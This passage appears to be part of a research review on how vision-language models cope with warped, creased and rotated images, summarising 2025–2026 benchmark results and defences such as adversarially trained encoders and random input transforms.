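Three of the four general models lost less than a point on warped paper. GPT-5.2 lost eight, but it lost almost as much on photographs of undistorted pages displayed on a screen, so photographing the page may have caused more of the loss than the creases did. Qwen3-VL-30B lost far more, 23 points, under strong elastic warps in VLM-RobustBench. The larger Qwen model in the paper test may be more robust, or creased paper may be a much milder distortion. The two tests used different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

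Most rotation tests on commercial models measure whether a model can detect the rotation. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, models were given two images and had to determine whether rotating one would produce the other. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5% of photographs but only 75.6% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 92.7% and 76.9%. A model could fail this test and still recognise every rotated object. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models can read a picture rotated by 180° but cannot work out from the upright picture what the rotated one would show.

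*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether commercial GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models could tell which way each symbol on an eye chart pointed. In their fast modes, GPT named 97% correctly and Gemini 43%. Claude and Gemini got almost none right on a chart where every symbol pointed up. These errors are weak evidence of whether tilting a photograph of a dog would stop a model from recognizing the dog.

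Robustness tests of newer systems still tend to leave out warps. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026) connected a vision encoder to the large language model GLM-5.3 and tested it on MMMU-Pro with noise, brightness and colour changes. Moderate noise made no clear difference, but extreme noise lowered the score by 21 points.

The optimised wrinkles were tested directly on four CLIP models and by transfer on six small, old models that generate text. The random elastic warps were tested on open models of up to 30 billion parameters. Commercial models have been tested on creased paper and on recognising rotations, but the newest models in the creased-paper test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 Pro, date from 2025. None of these studies optimises a warp, or runs a grid search over rotations, against a leading model of late 2026.

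### Defences

Neither March study tests a defence, though Saxena and colleagues recommend training on elastic warps, resampling and flips. The paper benchmark offers some support for this advice. Between two versions of PaddleOCR-VL, a document reader with 0.9 billion parameters, the score rose by 5 points on warped pages and 14 on pages photographed with a tilted camera, but by only 1 on scans. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026) describes one change aimed at such pages, in which the model outlines each block of text with several points instead of a rectangle so that the outline can follow a curve. The model's developers also built the benchmark, and the improvement is on natural distortions, not distortions chosen by an attacker.

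Lin and colleagues tried making the model divide both versions of a resized picture in the same way. Disagreement between the two answers fell by 3 to 9 points, with small gains or losses in accuracy. This prevents a sudden change in how the model divides the picture, but a warp that doesn't alter the picture's size doesn't cause that change.

Defences against deliberate attacks still concentrate on pixel noise. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave LLaVA an encoder adversarially trained on a very large set of captioned images. Under strong L∞ attacks, accuracy on questions about images was 11.7% higher on average than with earlier hardened encoders. Adversarially training LLaVA without such an encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images.

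Malik and colleagues also found that randomly transforming each image before passing it to the model restored much of an undefended model's accuracy, provided the attacker did not know about the step. Random changes easily disrupt delicate noise patterns, but they have less to disrupt in a wrinkle, which is coarser and does most of its harm even when it is random. Noise-trained encoders might help against very small warps, as noise training did for classifiers, but none of these studies tested either defence on warped images.
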